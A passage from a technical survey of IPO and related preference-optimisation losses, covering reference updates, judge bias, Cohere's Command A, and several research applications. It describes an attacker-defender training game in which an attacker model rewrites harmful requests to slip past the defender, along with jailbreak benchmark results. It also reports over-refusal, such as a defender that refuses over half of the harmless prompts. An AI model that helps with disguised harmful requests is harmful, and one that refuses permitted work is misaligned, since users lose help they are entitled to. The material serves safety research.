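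TRL can optionally update the reference model during training. By default, it replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% of the current policy and 40% of the old reference. IPO's target then applies to the gap from the latest reference, not the original one. Suppose τ is 0.1, the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, and a pair has reached its target gap of 5. If mixing the weights moves the log-probabilities in the same proportion, the new reference accounts for 3 of those 5 units, so the gap drops to 2 and training pushes it back up to 5. The total gap from the original reference is now 8, and each further update allows another 3.

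With Saeidi and colleagues' batch size of 8, one pass through UltraFeedback takes nearly 7,900 steps, enough for 15 updates and a total gap of 50. The original model then makes up about one millionth of the reference. With Gorbatovski and colleagues' batch size of 128, one pass takes about 480 steps and ends before the first update. A paper could describe either run as using "TRL defaults" for this option.

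A moving reference therefore weakens regularisation at the same τ, which could account for part of any improvement. A fair test would compare its quality with that of fixed-reference runs at smaller values of τ, at the same KL divergence from the original model. The trust-region paper addresses this trade-off, reporting that quality declines less when the policy moves far from the original model.

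*Pre-DPO* changes the reference in another way. It first trains a model on the preferences, then uses that model as the reference when training the original policy again. The best τ was generally larger than for ordinary DPO, so a value tuned with one reference may be wrong for another, even when the loss is the same.

### What a judge's score measures

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a length-controlled score alongside the plain win rate. It fits a regression to the judgements to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' results, this correction reverses the order of IPO and SimPO on all three models.

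| Model | IPO, plain | SimPO, plain | IPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.7% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 27.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.8% | 23.3% | 24.5% | 23.1% |

SimPO probably produced longer answers. The differences are small, but papers often rank losses by differences of this size. The correction covers only length, so a judge's preference for lists, headings or a confident tone can still affect the result.

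The choice of benchmark can matter more than correcting for length. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard it won 15.9% of comparisons while SimPO won 22.3%. The two benchmarks use different prompts and opponents, so a developer has to decide which is closer to the intended use.

The judge may also have the same preferences as whoever labelled the training data. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval 2. A high score shows that the policy has learned to write what such a judge prefers, but human users may want something else. Gorbatovski and colleagues also used Kimi K2.5 as the judge on MT-Bench, which is a useful check. On the 8B model, pairwise losses kept their advantage, but DPO scored slightly higher than IPO, the reverse of their order on AlpacaEval 2.

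IPO's theoretical advantage concerns how far a policy moves from its reference, which a win rate doesn't measure. Two policies can have the same win rate even if one has drifted much further and lost abilities that the benchmark didn't test. Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against KL divergence for their Llama models, and IPO's results were similar to those of the other pairwise losses.

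Problems with checkable answers don't need a judge, but an average score can still obscure a decline on individual benchmarks. In the maths experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, both IPO and DPO more than doubled the base model's average of 13.4%. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, however, the base model solved 2.9%, IPO 1.3% and DPO 1.1%. Supervised fine-tuning had already cut the base model's score to 0.8%, and IPO and DPO each recovered only a small part of that drop.

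## Where IPO and its relatives have been used

Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, used IPO for one part of Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model whose weights it released in 2025. The other documented uses are research demonstrations, and DPO usually did about as well when researchers also tried it in the same role. Squared losses on log-ratios have been used more widely with explicit rewards than with preference labels.

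### The safety expert in Command A

Cohere's technical report, *Command A* (2025), describes training six expert models, including one for code and one for safety, then averaging their weights in proportions found by manual search. Cohere used IPO for the safety expert, mainly to stop it from refusing harmless requests, a common side effect of learning to decline similar harmful ones. Supervised fine-tuning taught the expert to be safe, while IPO trained it on pairs in which the more helpful answer was preferred. The two losses had equal weight. IPO and DPO performed similarly, and SLiC gave a worse balance between refusing too much and too little.

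The supervised loss also acts on the absolute probability of good answers, as does the term that Jiang and colleagues proposed, whereas IPO acts only on probability ratios.

It is hard to tell how much of IPO's effect remained in the released model. After merging the experts, Cohere ran a final "polishing" stage of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which *Command A* says had the biggest effect on safe and helpful responses. Cohere also tried IPO on the general instruction-following model that the first experts started from, but SRPO (self-improving robust preference optimisation) performed better. Cohere used SRPO again for polishing.

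SRPO, which Azar co-invented, is a relative of IPO that also works directly with the preference probability. One policy writes a response and a second revises it. The second learns to maximise the chance that a rater prefers the revision, while the first learns to write responses that the second can't improve. A KL penalty applies to both. Unlike IPO's best policy, SRPO's solution doesn't depend on μ, the distribution that supplied the training responses.

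Other open models of 2025 used different preference losses. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 3 with DPO, and Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO. Some developers don't disclose their preference loss, so the number of released models that used IPO is unknown.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

A much more detailed account of IPO changing a model's behaviour comes from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta published in December 2025. Developers often make a model safer by finding prompts that cause it to misbehave, training it to resist them, and then looking for new ones. Paulus and colleagues instead train the attacking and defending models at the same time, so that each adapts to the other. In each round:

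1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it in two ways.
2. A judge model checks whether each version keeps the original meaning.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten requests and writes two responses to each.
4. The judge picks the better response of each pair. For a harmless request, this is the more helpful one. For a harmful request, it is the one that better steers the user towards safe, related information.
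5. The judge compares the attacker's two versions by the opposite standard, so the attacker gains when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

The swapped standard rewards the attacker only for making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. In a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, the attacker could also win by provoking gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. The attacker and defender have separate weights because a model that can write good attacks is unlikely to be a safe defender.

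Paulus and colleagues used comparisons because language models are more reliable at picking the better of two responses than at assigning scores. They derived one version of the training with DPO's loss and another with IPO-MD, which doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model.

The attacker's side of the derivation gives another reason to prefer IPO. How well a rewritten request works depends on which response the defender writes, so the derivation averages over responses. The DPO version averages log-odds, while IPO averages probabilities, which is what the judge's votes estimate. If one version of a request beats the other 99% of the time with half of the responses and 50% of the time with the rest, the average probability is 74.5%, but averaging the log-odds gives 91%. In practice, the judge compares the attacker's versions using only the better response to each, so neither training program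 follows its derivation exactly.

IPO-MD requires samples from a mixture of the policy and the reference. The program approximates this mixture with a model whose weights are a running average of the policy's past weights. If the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, the original model's share drops below 1% after 100 steps, and runs last up to 1,000 steps. The sampler is then a smoothed, slightly outdated copy of the policy that contains almost none of the reference. The smoothing still mattered, since replacing the average with the current policy in the DPO version with Qwen2.5 7B raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 8.5% to 49.5%.

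Both versions sample this way, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the loss. The table also includes Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both roles, and a version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, using scores from the judge. Arena-Hard measures usefulness. The next four rows for each model give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, so lower is better. The last row gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

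| Model and test | Original | Self-RedTeam | DPO-MD | IPO-MD | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 64.4 | 51.5 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 11.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 13.0 | 31.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
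| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 | 39.2 | 20.7 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 15.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| DAN | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 78.8 | 45.6 |

IPO-MD made both models much safer on most tests without making them less useful. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed within 0.2 points of the original. DPO-MD achieved nearly the same results, so most of the improvement came from the game rather than from IPO's loss. GRPO did worse than either method on Qwen. On Llama it produced the safest model, but that model refused more than half of the harmless prompts and lost much of its usefulness.

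The two preference losses differ most clearly on Llama. The IPO-MD model answered more of the harmless prompts than the DPO-MD model, but it complied with 10.9% of HarmBench's plain harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for DPO-MD. On both measures, IPO-MD falls between the original model and DPO-MD, which is consistent with IPO keeping the policy closer to the reference.

The regularisation strengths are uncertain, however. Both versions used a setting of 0.1, which gives a target gap of 5 under IPO's usual loss. But the loss that Paulus and colleagues print for the game also multiplies h by τ, which raises the target gap to 1/(2τ²), or 50, and lowers the effective τ to 0.01. If the code follows the printed formula, IPO was less regularised than DPO near the reference.

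The researchers also tested the defenders against published attacks that adapt to the target model. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 42–49% of the time against the original models, but only 8–10% of the time against the IPO-MD defenders. A third method, which searches for unreadable strings, still succeeded against the IPO-MD defenders on 30% of requests for Qwen and 35% for Llama, compared with 25% and 24% against the DPO-MD defenders. Neither defender had trained on attacks of that kind.

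### Limiting harm with a second win rate

A more direct way to balance helpfulness against harm is to give each response two win rates. Let a(y) be the chance that a response is more helpful than one from the reference policy, and c(y) the chance that it is more harmful. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, maximise the first, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average of the second below a limit. Their method, PD-IPO (primal-dual IPO), charges the policy a price λ for harm. The best policy at that price has

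h(y, y′) = [ a(y) − a(y′) − λ( c(y) − c(y′) ) ] / τ

Suppose one response has a helpfulness win rate of 0.7 and a harmfulness win rate of 0.8, and another has 0.3 and 0.2. At τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the gap is 1 in favour of the more helpful response. At λ = 1, it is 2 in favour of the less harmful one. The full algorithm raises λ when the policy's harm exceeds the limit and lowers λ when the harm is well below it.

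PD-IPO first trains a policy for helpfulness alone with IPO. If h_help is that policy's gap, a second policy then minimises

E[ ( h − h_help + λ( c(y) − c(y′) )/τ )² ]

The algorithm uses the first policy in place of the helpfulness win rates, although it has already estimated those rates and could in principle put them directly into the loss.

Wei and colleagues compared PD-IPO with several DPO-based methods, including SafeDPO and their own PD-DPO. Public reward and cost models scored the responses. Higher scores are better in every column, and the 95% confidence intervals extend less than one point either way.

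| Method | Llama 3 8B, harmlessness | Llama 3 8B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

On Llama, PD-IPO did better on both measures than every method it was compared with. On Qwen it was by far the least harmful, though PD-DPO at λ = 1 was more helpful. The two methods' λ values are not comparable, since one multiplies a win rate and the other a score. These are the largest reported gains for an IPO-based method over DPO-based ones, but the loss may not be the cause. PD-IPO trained on fresh responses from the starting model and compared each repeatedly with others to estimate its win rates. Tang and colleagues had found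 that comparisons involving the starting model's own responses make better training data. Training PD-DPO on the same comparisons would test whether the data explains the gains.

The theory behind PD-IPO explicitly uses IPO's bounded preferences. The algorithm uses the reference policy's responses to estimate how harmful the current policy is, weighting each response by π/π_ref. Bounded win rates guarantee that these weights are finite, but the guarantee is weak, since the limit on a weight is e^90 with the settings from Wei and colleagues' small simulations.

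### Labels from small models

Human comparisons are expensive, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) asked whether a very small model could replace most of them. The researchers trained a scorer with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and used it to label the other 70%. They then trained a much larger model on that 70%, using either the human labels or the small model's.

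They also tried weighting each pair by the small model's confidence. If the small model assigns probability p to the winning response being preferred, the weight is C = 2p − 1, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 1. The table gives averages over three datasets. Each score is the percentage of prompts on which a separate reward model preferred the trained model's response to that of the supervised model from which training started. rDPO is a version of DPO that corrects for mislabelled pairs.

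| Large model and loss | Human labels | Small model's labels | Small model's labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B, DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| OPT 13B, IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT 13B, rDPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, rDPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |

Weighting helped all three losses on average. The overall gain over human labels was about 3.3 percentage points, which Afzali and colleagues report as a 5% relative improvement. IPO gained slightly more than DPO and slightly less than rDPO, but each number comes from a single run, so this order is unreliable.

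A more natural way to use the same confidence in IPO is to average the loss over both possible labels, in proportions p and 1 − p, as online IPO does. This shrinks the target gap from 1/(2τ) to C/(2τ), whereas weighting a pair scales its gradient but leaves the target unchanged. At p = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, the weighted loss has a target of 5 and a fifth of the usual gradient, while the averaged loss has a target of 1. Both have the same gradient at h = 0, so a short run might not distinguish them.

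DPO and IPO also appear interchangeable in personalisation. *POPI* (2025) uses one model to condense information about a user into a short text, which a second model uses as context for its answers. The method was built around DPO, and replacing DPO with IPO gave comparable results. In this version of the loss, the reference policy is not given the text about the user, so the log-ratio gap includes the effect of the text itself.

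### What a preference dataset is worth

*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) used IPO to measure how much each source of preference data contributes to a model. This could help price a dataset or trace unwanted behaviour to its source. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average improvement from adding a source to each possible combination of the others. Nine sources form 511 combinations, and training a model on each would take a great deal of compute.

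Their solution is to train on one source at a time, using the latest policy as the reference for the next. If training on one source always changes the log-odds between two responses by the same amount, whatever the starting policy, the changes add up:

log π_S(y) = log π₀(y) + Σ_i [ log π_i(y) − log π₀(y) ] + constant

Here π₀ is the original model, π_i is the model trained on source i alone, and the sum runs over the sources in a combination S. Nine training runs are then enough to score a fixed set of responses under every combination. The formula can't generate new text, because it needs the probabilities of complete responses.

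IPO suits this argument better than DPO does, because the proof assumes that the loss for every source has a finite minimum. Tamine and colleagues built their pairs from UltraFeedback by taking the best and worst response to each prompt. This leaves one label per pair, so DPO's loss has no finite minimum. IPO's loss has one, but the proof also requires the minimum to be unique, and with so few responses per prompt it is not.

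The formula was tested on real networks by comparing its predictions with models trained on three, six or nine sources in sequence, starting from four base models. The average error was at most twice the difference between runs with different random seeds. DPO was used only in supplementary experiments.

The resulting values apply to training on the sources in sequence, which is not the usual practice. Suppose two sources contain the same pair with the same label, and τ is 0.1. The total target gap is 10 if the model is trained on them one after the other with a moving reference, but 5 if it is trained on the combined dataset. A source that repeats another could therefore look more valuable than it would be in an ordinary mixture.

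### Squared losses with explicit rewards

IPO has to work out the strength of a preference from win-or-lose labels. When a reward model or an automatic test can score each response, the squared loss can use the scores instead. Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), which Cohere used throughout Command A's training, does this. For two responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards R(y₁) and R(y₂), its loss can be set beside IPO's:

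CoPG: τ² · ( h − ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) )/τ )²

IPO: ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

IPO and CoPG both regress the log-ratio gap onto a target. IPO is CoPG with a reward difference of ½ for every pair, apart from a factor of τ², which doesn't change which policy minimizes the loss.

For Cohere's code expert, the reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, or −1 if the response contained no valid code. At τ = 0.1, CoPG's target gap for a program that passes every test is 1 over a program that passes 90%, 8 over one that passes 20%, and 20 over a response with no valid code. IPO's target would be 5 in all three cases. If two programs both pass every test, CoPG's target gap is zero, which keeps their relative odds the same as under the reference policy.

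CoPG's targets never conflict, unlike IPO's, because the reward difference between A and C is always the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. One policy can therefore match every target. That policy is the optimal RLHF policy for the reward R, and it doesn't depend on where the responses came from, as long as the data cover them all.

In exchange, CoPG loses IPO's limit on how strong a preference can be, unless the reward is bounded. A reward model fitted to unanimous labels can produce very large reward differences. Cohere reduced this risk by training its reward model on soft labels, giving even its most trusted comparisons a probability of 0.999 instead of 1. A perfect fit to such a label gives a reward difference of log 999, about 6.9. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 69, whereas the gap for IPO's best policy is never above 10.

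Three other methods use the same idea. REBEL, from 2024, has CoPG's loss for a pair but replaces the reference with the previous round's policy. The other two work with single responses. With u(y) for log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), the closed form of RLHF's best policy says that

τ u(y) = R(y) − τ log Z

Comparing two responses cancels Z, but a loss on one response has to supply it. Moonshot AI's objective for its Kimi models replaces τ log Z with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, and uses the policy that wrote them as the reference:

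( R(y) − average reward − τ u(y) )²

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), from 2025, changes the reward so that Z can be computed exactly. It replaces R(y) with q(y), the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. Whatever the original rewards looked like, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the reference policy's responses (ignoring ties), so

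Z = ∫₀¹ e^(q/τ) dq = τ( e^(1/τ) − 1 )

At τ = 0.1, τ log Z is about 0.77. The best policy therefore raises the probability of responses in roughly the top 23% and lowers the probability of the rest. It makes the best response ten times as likely as before and a median response about one-fifteenth as likely.

If a rater always picks the response with the higher score, QRPO's quantile q(y) is also a win rate: the probability that y beats a response sampled from the reference policy. QRPO then has the same optimal policy as IPO with μ equal to π_ref, but it trains on scores for individual responses instead of preference pairs.

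Developers have used these losses on large released models. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with its own squared loss, and the Swiss institutions behind the open model Apertus used QRPO. Apertus was trained to raise a bounded win rate under a KL penalty, so its training is closer to IPO's original objective than the choice of loss suggests.
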